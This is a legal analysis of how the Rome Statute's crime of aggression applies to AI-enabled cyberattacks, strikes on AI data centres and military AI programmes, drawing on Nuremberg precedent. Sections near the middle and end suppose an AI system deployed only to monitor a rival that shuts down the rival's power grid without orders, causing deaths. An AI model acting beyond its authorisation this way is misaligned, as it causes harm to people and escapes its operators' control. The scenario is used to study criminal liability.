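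The best-known test proposed outside the Court is in the Tallinn Manual, which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that counts as one. It suggests eight factors for judging this, including how severe, immediate and direct the effects are and whether the operation has a military character. The Council of Advisers thought the test could be a starting point, but warned that it was not designed for the higher threshold in Article 8 bis.

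### Disabling without destroying

Governments broadly accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force, but they disagree about how much harm it must do. *Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (Aw, 2025) compares the prosecutors' draft policy with what states said in a UN working group. Supporters of the Common African Position on cyberspace roughly share the prosecutors' view that an operation qualifies if it causes physical damage, injury or death comparable to that of a conventional attack. Some states leave open whether an operation without physical damage might also qualify. Others want more discussion or have said nothing. Aw considers the prosecutors' approach defensible but doubts that they need to set a threshold now. She would like them to rely more on states' views and less on scholarship.

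The Council of Advisers was also divided over which cyber uses of force could be manifest violations, a stricter question than whether force was used at all. A few members would require death or injury, some would accept large-scale physical destruction, and others were willing to consider a loss of function without physical damage. They generally agreed that purely economic harm would not be enough, and most thought the same of election interference and attacks on financial infrastructure, depending on the consequences. They expected that an operation without casualties or large-scale destruction would only rarely lead to a prosecution for aggression.

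The list of acts of aggression gives some support to counting a loss of function as armed force. A blockade can close a port without damaging anything, because ships stay away for fear of being sunk. An occupying army that meets no resistance may not break much either, and troops who stay in a country after the agreement allowing them there has ended may do no harm beyond being there. Armed force therefore cannot always mean destruction. The obvious reply is that all these examples involve soldiers or warships on the scene that could kill people, whereas a malware attack need not.

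Caution is also practical, because the ban on force and the right of self-defence are connected. The advisers noted that the United States holds that any illegal use of force justifies force in self-defence, whereas many other governments require a graver use of force. If lawyers lowered the threshold to prosecute more leaders, they might also give governments more excuses to answer a hacking operation with missiles. Several advisers preferred to leave lesser operations to diplomacy, economic measures and the separate rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

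Defendants would also argue that the law did not warn them. The drafters took the seven acts from a 1974 resolution that governments wrote without network attacks in mind, and the Court may not extend a crime by analogy. The prosecutors replied in their draft that no analogy is needed, because the Statute's terms are technology-neutral and ordinary methods of interpretation are enough. They cited Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who thought it did not matter whether anyone had applied the law to such facts before, as long as it could reasonably apply to them.

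This answer is convincing where people have died. A leader who orders an attack on a hospital's electricity supply cannot plausibly claim to be surprised that a court regards it as violence. The answer is less convincing where the operation only switches something off, because governments have not agreed whether that is force. A defendant could point to official statements by several states, perhaps including his own, to show that the law was unsettled when he acted.

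### Three versions of Case 3

The answer in Case 3 depends on what the operation does to the grid and the nuclear command system. If the power fails for an hour and returns with no deaths or damaged equipment, most lawyers would probably not call the operation armed force. Hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours in December 2015, so such an outage is possible without advanced AI. Causing one would very likely be an unlawful intervention, and the rival could respond with countermeasures, but a prosecution for aggression would be unlikely.

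If the grid stays down for weeks and people die in hospitals and unheated homes, this is the clearest case of aggression by cyber means alone. The consequences are like those of bombing the power stations, and (b) covers the use of any weapons against another state's territory. The defence would probably argue that the malware did not kill the patients directly and that a hospital with better generators might have saved them. The advisers left open how direct the link between the operation and a death must be. But in discussing war crimes, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor gave the example of deleted data that stops a power plant and leads to civilian deaths, and thought this could be charged as an attack on civilians. It would be odd for prosecutors to take a narrower view of the same deaths when charging aggression.

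In the third and hardest version, the operation silently disables the rival's nuclear command system. Nobody dies, no equipment is damaged, and the rival does not notice for a month. Strategically this is much worse than the hour without power, because the rival could not have answered a nuclear attack. If commandos had crossed the border and cut the cables, few lawyers would hesitate to call it a use of armed force. But a test that considers only death, injury and physical damage would not cover this operation. The advisers raised almost exactly this question, whether a lower-scale attack could lead to a prosecution if it compromised military systems, but did not answer it.

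A prosecutor could argue that the silent operation was an attack on the rival's armed forces under (d), because such attacks ordinarily aim to put weapons out of action. This argument has some merit, but a court that construes the definition strictly might well reject it if nothing else happened. If the state goes on to invade or launch missiles, prosecutors would treat the operation as part of the larger attack. If it instead issues an ultimatum and the rival yields, the leader would have a good chance of avoiding liability, because the operation may not be armed force and the threat certainly is not.

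The defence would have an even easier case if the AI system had only broken into the command network and left code there that could disable it later. The state would then have spied on its rival and prepared an attack, but not yet used the code. *Criminalization of Cyberattacks under the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute* (2022) likewise limits the Court's reach to a very small subset of cyber operations whose consequences are similar to those of a physical attack.

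### An AI system that attacks without an order

In the cases so far, the state meant to attack. Suppose instead that the government deploys its AI system only to monitor the rival's networks, but the system shuts down the grid without an order from anyone in the government, and people die.

Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It also answers for private persons who exercise governmental authority or who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. An AI system fits none of these categories, because the articles cover people and institutions. But the armed forces that deploy and run the system are an organ of the state, so an attack by their equipment would very probably count as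 the state's conduct.

The state's responsibility is less certain if a company runs the system under contract. Under the International Court of Justice's strict test, the state must have had effective control of the operation in which the wrong occurred, and the government could say that it had controlled only the monitoring. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control, for organised armed groups. The state might also become responsible afterwards. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had made the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran its own act by approving it and keeping the hostages. A government that finds that its AI has crippled a rival, then leaves the grid off and makes demands, would be in a similar position.

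Even if the attack counts as the state's conduct, it may not be an act of aggression, because lawyers disagree about whether a state can use force by accident. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but neither government treated the incident as the start of a war. The missile killed nobody, though, and Pakistan might have reacted more strongly to an accident that left its hospitals without power for weeks.

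A finding against the state would also leave open whether any leader is guilty, since the crime requires a person to have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act. Wilmshurst and colleagues point out that only human beings can commit crimes under the Rome Statute, so nobody can prosecute an AI system, although people can use it as a tool. The Council of Advisers warned against confusing two kinds of control. The rules on state responsibility concern the state's control over the group or company that acted, while the leadership clause concerns the accused's ability to control the state. A head of government might easily meet the leadership requirement without knowing about the attack.

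The advisers reached a similar result for NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017 that spread to companies in many other countries. They thought that causing the unanticipated damage outside Ukraine might have been reckless, but could not be a crime of aggression because nobody had the necessary intent. An AI system that attacked a country its operators did not intend to attack would raise the same problem. In their draft policy, the prosecutors said only that they would apply the usual principles to AI, including the requirement of a guilty mind. ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the Court, asked them to explain how responsibility works when a semi-autonomous or opaque system influences a decision, and what it means to foresee the results of using such a system.

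The harder case is a leader who did not order this particular attack but authorised the system to choose when, and perhaps what, to strike. He has still decided that there may be an attack. The advisers agreed that such a "blank check" should have the same consequences whether the attack is physical or digital. They did not agree on whether a broad delegation was enough to prosecute, and some thought it might depend on how closely the government had been involved in planning the operation.

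## The requirement of a manifest violation of the UN Charter

A state can use armed force illegally without its leaders committing the crime of aggression, because the act must also, "by its character, gravity and scale", be a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Kress calls this threshold arguably the most important part of the definition. Kress explains that "gravity" and "scale" exclude force that is not intense enough, such as a brief exchange of fire at a border, while "character" excludes force whose legality reasonable international lawyers dispute. A large war can therefore fall short of the threshold if its legality is open to serious argument, as can a plainly illegal raid if it is small.

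### How states agreed on the threshold

*The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression* (Kress and von Holtzendorff, 2010) recounts the negotiations, in which Kress was a member of the German delegation. Many non-aligned countries wanted to adopt the 1974 list of acts without further conditions, while many NATO members insisted that only more serious violations should be criminal. A 2002 discussion paper already required a "flagrant" violation, and one of its options would have limited the crime to wars of aggression and acts that aimed at, or resulted in, the occupation or annexation of territory. Delegates also considered borrowing the term "armed attack" from the Charter's article on self-defence, and requiring proof that the state intended to occupy or annex territory.

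The drafters eventually kept the list and added the threshold. They changed "flagrant" to "manifest" without any official explanation, and the report of a 2006 meeting records only a general preference for the new word. Their decision not to require occupation or annexation matters for AI, because that requirement would have excluded most of the attacks that AI strategists worry about. A state that wants to cripple its rival's nuclear forces, for example, may have no interest in the rival's land.

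The word "character" was included because the ban on force is clear at its core but has a grey area around it. Kress and von Holtzendorff did not want criminal judges to settle disputes between governments about that grey area, because the Court could then become another place for governments to pursue politics. They concede that a 2005 working paper mentioned this second function of the threshold only cautiously, but say that most of the states that insisted on the threshold clearly understood it to have both functions.

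At Kampala the United States, which attended as a non-member of the Court, tried to define part of the grey area. The head of its delegation argued that people who use force to prevent genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity should not risk prosecution, whatever governments thought of its legality. The American draft would have made a violation manifest only if it was "objectively evident to any State" acting normally and in good faith, and would have exempted force used to prevent those crimes.

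The great majority of delegations rejected this. Wong quotes an account by Kress and others, according to which many delegations thought it wrong to decide such a question in the last hours of a conference, and their refusal does not mean that they rejected the content. Wong opposes any distinction between good and bad aggression, because it would depend on the politics of whoever drew it. But she thinks the threshold may exclude humanitarian intervention anyway, since lawyers disagree about whether it is legal. That would give the Americans much of what they wanted, although any protection for a leader would come from the dispute among lawyers rather than from his motive.

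### Understandings 6 and 7

The conference adopted two Understandings on the threshold. Understanding 6 describes aggression as the most serious and dangerous form of the illegal use of force and requires a court to consider all the circumstances, including the gravity of the acts and their consequences. Under Understanding 7, which the United States proposed, the three components together "must be sufficient to justify a 'manifest' determination", and no one component can meet the standard by itself.

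One very strong component is not enough, but it is less clear whether two are. Wong thinks the first sentence of Understanding 7 suggests that each component must be sufficient, while the second seems to leave room for two. She concludes that judges must consider all three but may still find a manifest violation if one is absent. Kress, who led the talks on the Understandings, has said they were meant to rule out a case in which one component was very prominent and the other two were missing altogether. That is consistent with Wong's view, but Article 8 bis joins the three components with "and", and defence lawyers would ask the Court to interpret it strictly. The Court may seldom face a case in which a component is entirely absent, because every attack has some scale. More often it will have to decide how weak a component can be.

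The legal force of the Understandings is also disputed. Opinio Juris' *Are the Aggression "Understandings" Valid?* (2010) argues that they have none and that judges should ignore them. The Advocate (2022), a Canadian lawyers' magazine, calls them non-binding but strongly persuasive. The Statute gives a role to the Elements but not to the Understandings. Ignoring Understanding 7 would change little, since the word "and" would remain in Article 8 bis. Understanding 6 is more useful to a prosecutor, because Article 8 bis does not mention consequences. The Advocate also derives a requirement of specific intent from Understanding 6, which seems wrong. That Understanding concerns the acts and their effects, and the delegates considered an intent requirement but chose the manifest violation threshold instead.

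"Manifest" is an objective standard, so a memorandum from a leader's own lawyers approving the attack does not protect him. The question is harder if outside lawyers agree with the memorandum. Kress's test depends on what reasonable lawyers think, but nobody has settled how many must disagree or who counts as reasonable. In 2003 the American and British governments claimed that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion of Iraq. Most international lawyers rejected the claim, but they could still argue today about whether the violation was manifest.

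### Does the threshold excuse smaller attacks?

Daniel Nsereko, who later became a judge of the Court, warned that exempting small attacks would encourage powerful states to launch "repeated short, sharp armed attacks" on weaker ones. Andreas Paulus, a German international lawyer, feared that governments would take the lack of a prosecution as proof that they had acted lawfully, so criminalising aggression might make it easier to use force. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Mirakmal Niyazmatov regret that international law now has two definitions of aggression. They think leaders may come to believe that conduct short of a manifest violation, such as Uganda's leaving its troops in Congo, does not breach the Charter at all.

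Wong considers these fears unfounded because the Charter prohibits small attacks as well as large ones, and a state that breaks the ban is responsible for it whether or not anyone can prosecute its leader. She also points out that O'Connell and Niyazmatov would treat every act on the 1974 list as manifest, which would make the threshold redundant.

Wong is right about the law, but Nsereko was predicting how leaders would behave. A leader who faces no trial, and whose state can ignore a demand for reparation, has less reason to hold back, even if he knows the attack is illegal. There is no evidence either way, since the Court has never tried anyone for aggression. Nsereko's phrase about short, sharp attacks does fit cyber operations better than almost anything that existed when he wrote it.

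### Character, gravity and scale in AI-enabled attacks

A state could use AI agents to switch off a rival's air-defence radars for an hour without killing anyone. It could do the same to the systems its rival needs to launch nuclear weapons. Another state might run a two-year campaign of thousands of intrusions, each stopping a port or a substation for an afternoon. In the deadly version of Case 3, the grid stays down for weeks and people die in hospitals. This analysis assumes that judges would accept all four as armed force, which is doubtful except in Case 3.

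*Character.* None of the attackers has a lawful excuse, because the rival has neither attacked nor prepared to. If they had sent bombers, they would indisputably have acted illegally. With bloodless cyber operations, the defence can argue that lawyers disagree about whether such an operation is force. Even if the judges decide that it is, they would have to explain how a violation could be manifest when many governments had not agreed that it was a violation. This defence is weak in Case 3, because the operation kills people.

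A prosecutor might argue for a broader meaning of "character". *Preemptive Nuclear Strikes and the Crime of Aggression*, a 2017 comment on ICC Forum, takes it to mean the intrinsic nature of the act, so choosing a nuclear deterrent as the target would itself count. Kress and von Holtzendorff say only that "character" mainly concerns the grey area, which leaves some room for this reading.

Disabling a state's radar for an hour has little gravity unless bombers follow. Disabling its nuclear command for an hour has no worse physical effects, so it is graver only if judges count strategic consequences. Understanding 6 helps the prosecutor because it refers to consequences without limiting them to deaths and damage. The ban on force also protects political independence, and a government that cannot retaliate may have to give in to the attacker's demands.

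The contrary argument is that a danger that never materialised is a risk, not a consequence. Judges would also have to decide whether the rival's submarines could still have fired, and neither side would want to give them the evidence. It seems reasonable to count strategic consequences when they have occurred, for example if the rival gave up territory during the blackout or suffered an attack that it could have deterred. If the systems came back after an hour and nothing else happened, a strict court would probably find the gravity insufficient, even if the rival's generals had been very frightened.

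*Scale.* Whether the strike on the deterrent has sufficient scale depends on what judges measure. It is a single short operation, but it disables a country's entire nuclear force. The Advocate thinks no transient use of force would seem to qualify. But duration is a poor guide, since the attack on Pearl Harbor lasted about two hours. On Wong's reading of Understanding 7, strong character and gravity might make up for doubtful scale, so whether two components suffice matters most for the strike on the deterrent.

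In the two-year campaign, scale is the component that most helps the prosecutor, provided that judges consider the intrusions together. The International Court of Justice was willing to consider a series of incidents cumulatively in 2003, when the United States claimed that Iranian attacks on shipping justified its destruction of Iranian oil platforms. The court found that even together the incidents did not amount to an armed attack. That case was about self-defence, but a similar approach might work for aggression if one plan linked the incidents. That approach would not help if each intrusion fell short of armed force, because adding such acts together does not make them armed force. A government with enough AI agents could keep every operation just below that threshold, and its leaders would probably escape liability.

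Of these attacks, only the deadly version of Case 3 is clearly a manifest violation, because it has no plausible justification, kills many people and affects the whole country.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

The threshold also applies to governments that fear another state's AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or possibly by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the position of the major AI powers, because a project of that size is relatively easy to disrupt.

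Suppose the rival in Case 1 bombs the data centre where the world's strongest AI is in training. Bombing another state's territory is on the list of acts of aggression, so a court would not need to consider difficult questions about cyber force. The strike is an act of aggression unless the Security Council authorised it or the rival was lawfully defending itself.

Covert sabotage is harder to bring under this requirement. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American law professors, summarised their study of how the United States might slow Chinese AI development by corrupting training data in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They think this is unlikely to be a use of force. It might break the rule against intervention if the purpose was to dictate what China does, but they believe carefully designed operations could avoid that too. They contrast this with Stuxnet,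 the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which many lawyers consider a use of force although no state had officially called it one.

#### When a state may strike first

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who think a state may act earlier usually cite the *Caroline*, an American ship that British soldiers seized in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, responded by setting out what became the standard test. The threat must be imminent, leaving no time for peaceful alternatives. Force must be necessary, and the state may use no more than it needs to stop the attack.

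ICC Forum's comment rejects even this right and accepts only "interceptive" self-defence against an attack already under way, such as a hypothetical American strike on the Japanese fleet as it sailed towards Pearl Harbor. It concludes that a pre-emptive nuclear strike would probably be a crime of aggression. Kress argues instead that because eminent lawyers have disagreed on the question since 1945, necessary and proportionate force against an imminent attack is in the grey area and cannot be a manifest violation. The leader who ordered it could therefore not be prosecuted for it, whichever side is right. The comment may still be correct about nuclear weapons, but if so, it is because a nuclear strike is hardly ever the least force that would stop the attack.

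The attack in Case 1 is hard to call imminent, because the state is training a model and has no plan to use force. Corn and Jensen at the Lieber Institute conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence. Necessity is also hard to show, because the rival could negotiate, impose sanctions, protect its own nuclear forces or build its own models.

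Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called threats to sabotage a rival's project unilateral and coercive. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. It argued that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power. It added that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

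As a legal claim, this goes too far. International law does not treat armament alone as force, and the article's reasoning would entitle every state to attack any rival about to overtake it. A better argument is that if the finished system would leave the other state unable to defend itself, waiting until an attack is imminent means waiting until resistance is useless. The Tallinn Manual includes a version of this idea, allowing a state to act in its last window of opportunity for effective defence. But it also requires that the attacker be clearly committed to launching an armed attack, and in Case 1 nobody has decided to attack, even though the window may be closing.

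An article published by Georgetown Law in 2022 goes further and defends pre-emptive force against some threats that are not imminent, on the ground that AI systems could judge more accurately when force is the last resort. The article concerns AI as the decision-maker, not AI projects as targets, and it describes its own position as controversial. One provocative article is hardly enough to show that reasonable lawyers are divided on the question.

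#### How far the grey area protects the striker

The closest precedent for bombing a data centre to prevent a future danger is Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Israel said it had acted in self-defence to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. If that is still the law, bombing the data centre would also violate the Charter, and the character of the attack would count towards finding the violation manifest.

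Governments have since made the line less clear. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a right to act against threats before they were fully formed. When Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the G7 leaders affirmed its right to defend itself, although many lawyers thought the attack illegal. A leader on trial for bombing an AI project would cite both in trying to extend a dispute about imminent attacks to distant ones. Judges should be wary of this argument, because accepting it could let the governments that most often use force narrow the crime by using force again.

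His position is much better in Case 2. The state has threatened to disable its rival's defences and could do so within minutes. If the rival bombs the data centre that runs the cyberweapon before the deadline, it can argue that the cyberattack was imminent, that bombing was the only way to stop it, and that the target was narrow. Some lawyers would still call the bombing illegal, but hardly anyone could call it manifestly illegal. The threat itself is not a crime, but it may excuse the victim's first strike.

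The size of the strike also matters. A night raid on an isolated site that kills two guards may lack gravity and scale even if it is obviously illegal. Judges might take a graver view if they counted the strategic effect, such as the state losing its lead in AI for several years. The argument about strategic consequences protected the rival when the target was a nuclear deterrent, but here it works against the rival.

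#### The data-centre strikes of 2026

States have already attacked data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Lawfare, Iran justified the strikes by saying that the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, and Iranian news agencies then published a list of further targets.

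Most legal writing on these strikes is about whether the buildings were lawful targets once fighting had begun. The Intercept (2026) suggested that server farms used by armed forces may now have the same status as bomb factories, though it was unclear whether the Amazon sites had any military use. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian attacks likely war crimes against civilians. Just Security's analysis expressly leaves aside whether Iran was entitled to use force against the two Gulf states, because the law on conduct in war applies either way.

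Debates about AI deterrence can easily miss that separation. Military use can make a data centre a lawful target during a war, but it does not give a rival the right to start one. If a state chose a purely military AI site, warned the staff to leave and destroyed it without killing any civilians, its leader might still have committed aggression. None of these strikes was a test of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, since Iran was already in a wider conflict and did not claim to be stopping a bid for superintelligence.

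*Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) explains why a leader who builds such an AI is much harder to charge with aggression than one who bombs it. The law on military force covers the start of wars and the way states fight them, but largely neglects peacetime preparation, when engineers build legal interpretations and value judgements into AI systems that will later shape the fighting. So in Case 1 the head of government who pursued decisive advantage could not be charged with aggression, while the rival who bombed his data centre could be if the raid was large enough. If the rival had secretly poisoned the training data instead, probably neither leader would have committed the crime.

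## When building military AI becomes preparation for an attack

Suppose a state with a large AI programme attacks another state in manifest violation of the UN Charter. A leader who ordered the attack is guilty whether or not the earlier programme counts as preparation. The programme matters more for leaders who took part in it but not in the order, such as a head of government who approved it and left office before the attack. They are guilty only if, when they worked on the programme, they were preparing the attack that later took place. The Nuremberg judges faced a similar question about Hjalmar Schacht, who organised the financing of German rearmament in the 1930s. Their reasoning would probably protect most officials who build military AI without a particular attack in mind.

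### Schacht and German rearmament

Schacht became president of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, in 1933, economics minister in 1934 and plenipotentiary for the war economy in 1935. He raised money for weapons through long-term loans and "Mefo bills", five-year notes that the Reichsbank guaranteed with little backing beyond its position as the central bank. He also planned how industry would convert to war production, stockpiled raw materials and controlled foreign exchange so that Germany could buy what it needed abroad. In May 1935 he wrote to Hitler that everything else should be subordinate to arming quickly and in quantity.

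At his trial Schacht said he had wanted a strong, independent Germany that other European countries would treat as an equal. He claimed that he tried to slow rearmament when he discovered the Nazis were preparing for aggressive war, and that he later joined plans to depose Hitler and then to assassinate him. His record only partly supports this account. From 1936 he did argue for spending less on arms, but for financial reasons. Hitler dismissed him from the Reichsbank in January 1939, twelve days after he and his fellow directors had called for drastic cuts in arms spending. But Schacht had merged Austria's central bank into the Reichsbank after the occupation of 1938, and that November he boasted that German armament had made the country's foreign policy possible.

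In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg had no doubt that Schacht was a central figure in rearmament. But it held that "rearmament of itself is not criminal", and that the prosecution had to show that he had carried it out as part of the Nazi plans to wage aggressive wars. He had not helped to plan any of the specific wars in the indictment and did not belong to Hitler's inner circle, so the case depended on inferring that he knew of the plans. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* records that Francis Biddle, the American judge, read out the tribunal's reasoning, including the point that a man who knew German finance so well was in a good position to see that the economic policy made sense only if its object was war. The judges nevertheless found that the prosecution had not proved his knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, and acquitted him over the Soviet judge's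 dissent.

Officials who run an AI programme could defend themselves much as Schacht did. They could say that they wanted their country to be strong and respected by its rivals, and most published American statements about AI dominance are consistent with that. But Schacht was acquitted partly because the judges had real doubts about the guilt of a man who had quarrelled with Göring, lost his posts and ended the war in a concentration camp. An official who supported the programme enthusiastically until the day of the attack would have a weaker defence.

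The International Court of Justice (1986) took a similar view of weapons in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The American government had cited Nicaragua's military build-up, which it considered excessive, as proof of aggressive intent. The judges thought this irrelevant, because a state is bound only by the limits on armaments it has accepted. By the same principle, an AI programme is not unlawful merely because it is very large or seems much bigger than the country's defence needs. But the principle concerns what states may own, so a prosecutor could still use a build-up as one piece of evidence about a leader's purpose.

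### The leaders the tribunal convicted

Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, spoke about rearmament in far more warlike terms than Schacht did. In May 1936 he opposed any financial limit on war production and wanted officials to consider all measures "from the standpoint of an assured waging of war", according to Harvard Law School Library. In 1938 he announced that he would expand the air force fivefold, with an emphasis on offensive weapons. But his guilt was so easy to prove because he took part in the decisions about particular countries. He attended the Hossbach Conference of November 1937, where Hitler secretly disclosed his aggressive aims to a few men he would need in a war, and the May 1939 meeting where Hitler told his military leaders that there was "no question of sparing Poland". He planned an air offensive against Czechoslovakia that proved unnecessary, and he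 commanded the air force in the attack on Poland.

Erich Raeder's case is closer to that of someone who runs an arms programme. He built up the German navy over fifteen years and admitted that the build-up had broken the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German forces after the First World War. He argued that Hitler had used the Hossbach Conference only to make the army rearm faster. The International Military Tribunal relied on more specific evidence. In June 1937 Raeder received a directive to make special preparations for war against Austria. He later received directives on the planned attacks on Czechoslovakia and Poland, and the one on Poland required the navy to support the army from the sea. Raeder also thought of invading Norway before Hitler did. In October 1939 the naval staff circulated a questionnaire about bases there, and a week later Raeder raised the matter with Hitler,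 who still wanted to keep Scandinavia neutral. The judges convicted him of planning aggressive war as well as waging it.

Walther Funk is the most useful comparison for AI, because he took over all three of Schacht's economic posts and did much the same work. He started after the Nazis had clearly defined their plans for aggressive war. A week before the invasion of Poland, he wrote to Hitler that his plans for the "financing of the war" were complete and that he had quietly converted Germany's foreign exchange into gold. Before the invasion of the Soviet Union, he helped plan the printing of rouble notes for the occupation. He was never a dominant figure, and the judges acquitted him of the wider conspiracy, but they convicted him for his economic preparation for particular wars, notably those against Poland and the Soviet Union.

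Karl Dönitz built and trained the submarine fleet, which was fully ready to fight when the war began. The judges did not find that he had prepared aggressive war, because he had not attended the conferences where Hitler announced his plans and there was no evidence that anyone had told him of the decisions made there. They convicted him of waging the war once it had started. Since they did find that a banker had prepared aggression by moving money into gold, the nature of the work evidently mattered less than whether the defendant knew which war it was for.

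These verdicts are limited evidence. The tribunal was applying its own charter, which concerned wars of aggression. It often described a defendant's whole career before declaring him guilty, so it is hard to tell which of Raeder's acts would have been enough without the others. The judgment does not bind the International Criminal Court, although the drafters of Article 8 bis took the words "planning", "preparation" and "initiation" from the Nuremberg charter.

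### What "planning" and "preparation" mean

Lawyers have found little in the post-war trials to define "planning" or "preparation". The Australian scholar Carrie McDougall concluded that the judges had not considered the terms closely enough for anyone to draw firm conclusions from the judgments. The International Law Commission noted that the Nuremberg tribunal had not clearly separated planning from preparation. The judges seem to have cared more about how much each defendant had contributed.

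In the ordinary meaning of the words, planning an act of aggression means helping to work out how the state will carry it out. The plan has to concern a specific operation. A national strategy that names AI dominance as a goal is not a plan in this sense, because it identifies no target. Freiburg and Zimmermann, two commentators on the Statute, think the accused must have attended the crucial meetings in person and given his views there. That seems too strict for modern governments, in which a leader might shape a war plan entirely by secure video or by marking up a draft.

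Preparation creates the conditions for the attack. It usually follows planning but can happen at the same time, and like planning, it must be directed at the attack. This last requirement matters for AI because a leader who acquires a system that makes an attack possible, when no attack is in view, has created a condition for an attack but was not preparing one.

A prosecutor must also show that the accused contributed to the particular attack charged. A campaign may contain several acts of aggression, and each leader answers only for those that resulted from his own contribution. Suppose a head of government has a system built to shut down a rival's radar before an air raid. If his successor instead uses it to run an invasion of a third country, the first leader did not prepare that invasion, and the air raid he prepared never took place.

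The drafters did not set a standard for how large a contribution to aggression must be, and the question remains unsettled. In cases about other crimes, the Court's judges have required an essential contribution from those who commit a crime jointly, which roughly means one without which the plan would have failed. They have required only a significant contribution from people who assist a group. A low standard would make it easier to prosecute officials who supplied one component of many, though the leadership clause excludes most of them. Under a high standard, defence lawyers would argue that the state could have attacked without the AI system, and this would often be true.

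### What the leader must intend and know

Wong explains that the definition of aggression, unlike that of genocide, requires no special intent, so the general rule in Article 30 of the Statute applies. The accused must have intended his own conduct, which she describes as intending to plan, prepare, initiate or execute the act of aggression. He must also have known the facts that made the force illegal and the violation manifest.

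She thinks this is a fairly low threshold, because people senior enough to meet the leadership clause can usually find out what they need to know. That is true of a leader who takes part in the final decision, but much less true of one who approves a research programme five years earlier. Even if he has access to every secret his government holds, he can't find out about a decision to attack that hasn't been made.

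#### Must he intend the attack itself?

Experts who met in Montreux in 2009 to draft the Elements treated the state's act as a circumstance of the crime, meaning part of the background to the leader's conduct. In theft, for example, one circumstance is that the goods belong to someone else, which the thief must know but does not cause. The philosopher Larry May supports this view of aggression because he thinks no single person's conduct can bring about something as collective as a war. Roger Clark, a law professor who took part in the negotiations, considers it reasonable for a leader who joins a war already in progress, but thinks that for an early planner the state's act looks more like a result of the planner's conduct.

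The difference matters because Article 30 sets a stricter test for results. The accused must either mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which lawyers generally take to mean virtual certainty. A compromise is to treat the violence as the result and its illegality as the circumstance. The leader must then have meant the state to use force, or been virtually certain that it would, while knowing the facts that made the force illegal. This seems the most sensible reading for AI programmes, since nobody can be aware of a circumstance that does not exist yet.

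Hoping for dominance meets neither requirement. A leader may want his country to be so strong that no rival dares to resist, perhaps because that would spare him a war. If he thinks there is a 40% chance of war, he is aware of a risk, but he has not decided to attack and is not virtually certain that an attack will happen. He also cannot know the facts that would make the force illegal, because it is not yet clear whom the state would attack or what the other side would have done.

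Whether a plan to attack "if needed" counts as preparing aggression depends on the condition. If the state would attack only after the rival attacked first, its leader has planned self-defence. If nobody has defined when an attack would be needed, which is probably typical of military planning, he has kept an option open and may not foresee a later decision to attack. But if the condition is that the rival refuses to hand over a province, he has decided to use illegal force unless he gets his way. If the rival refuses and he attacks, it is hard to see why the condition should excuse him. The Statute contains no rule on conditional intent, however, so a court would have to develop one.

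#### Mistakes about law and mistakes about fact

According to Wong, Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of the later American trials at Nuremberg, holds that those tribunals convicted only defendants who knew that the war was illegal. The chairman of the drafting talks on Article 8 bis rejected requiring such knowledge because it might encourage leaders to be wilfully blind to the law. A leader therefore cannot rely on a memorandum in which his own lawyers approved the attack.

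A mistake about the facts can excuse a leader who strikes first. Suppose his AI system analyses satellite images and intercepted messages and wrongly warns that a rival will launch missiles within the hour. He believes the warning and attacks. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it leaves the accused without the required knowledge, and he did not know that no attack was imminent. The prosecutor would have to prove that he did not really believe the warning, for instance by showing that his analysts had told him the same system had raised three false alarms that month. Governments that rely on AI for warnings may therefore give their leaders a defence, sincere or not, that was harder to construct when a human intelligence chief had to vouch for the claim.

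#### If the AI system begins the attack

Even if a court attributes an attack that nobody ordered to the state, the leader is guilty only if he had the required intent and knowledge. A head of government who deploys a system to monitor a rival's networks, and learns afterwards that it has shut down the grid, did not mean to use force. If tests had shown that the system attacked without orders in one exercise out of ten, he was reckless, but that risk is far below virtual certainty, and a court seems unlikely to convict him of aggression.

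He could be guilty if he knew roughly when the system would strike. If he instructs it to disable the grid as soon as the rival moves its army, and knows that the rival will hold routine exercises next week, he has in effect ordered an attack for next week. He could also become guilty after the attack has started. If he learns of it while the grid is down, can stop it and tells his staff to let it continue, he has adopted the attack as his own and is helping to execute it. If he does nothing, he is harder to prosecute, because Article 8 bis does not mention omissions.

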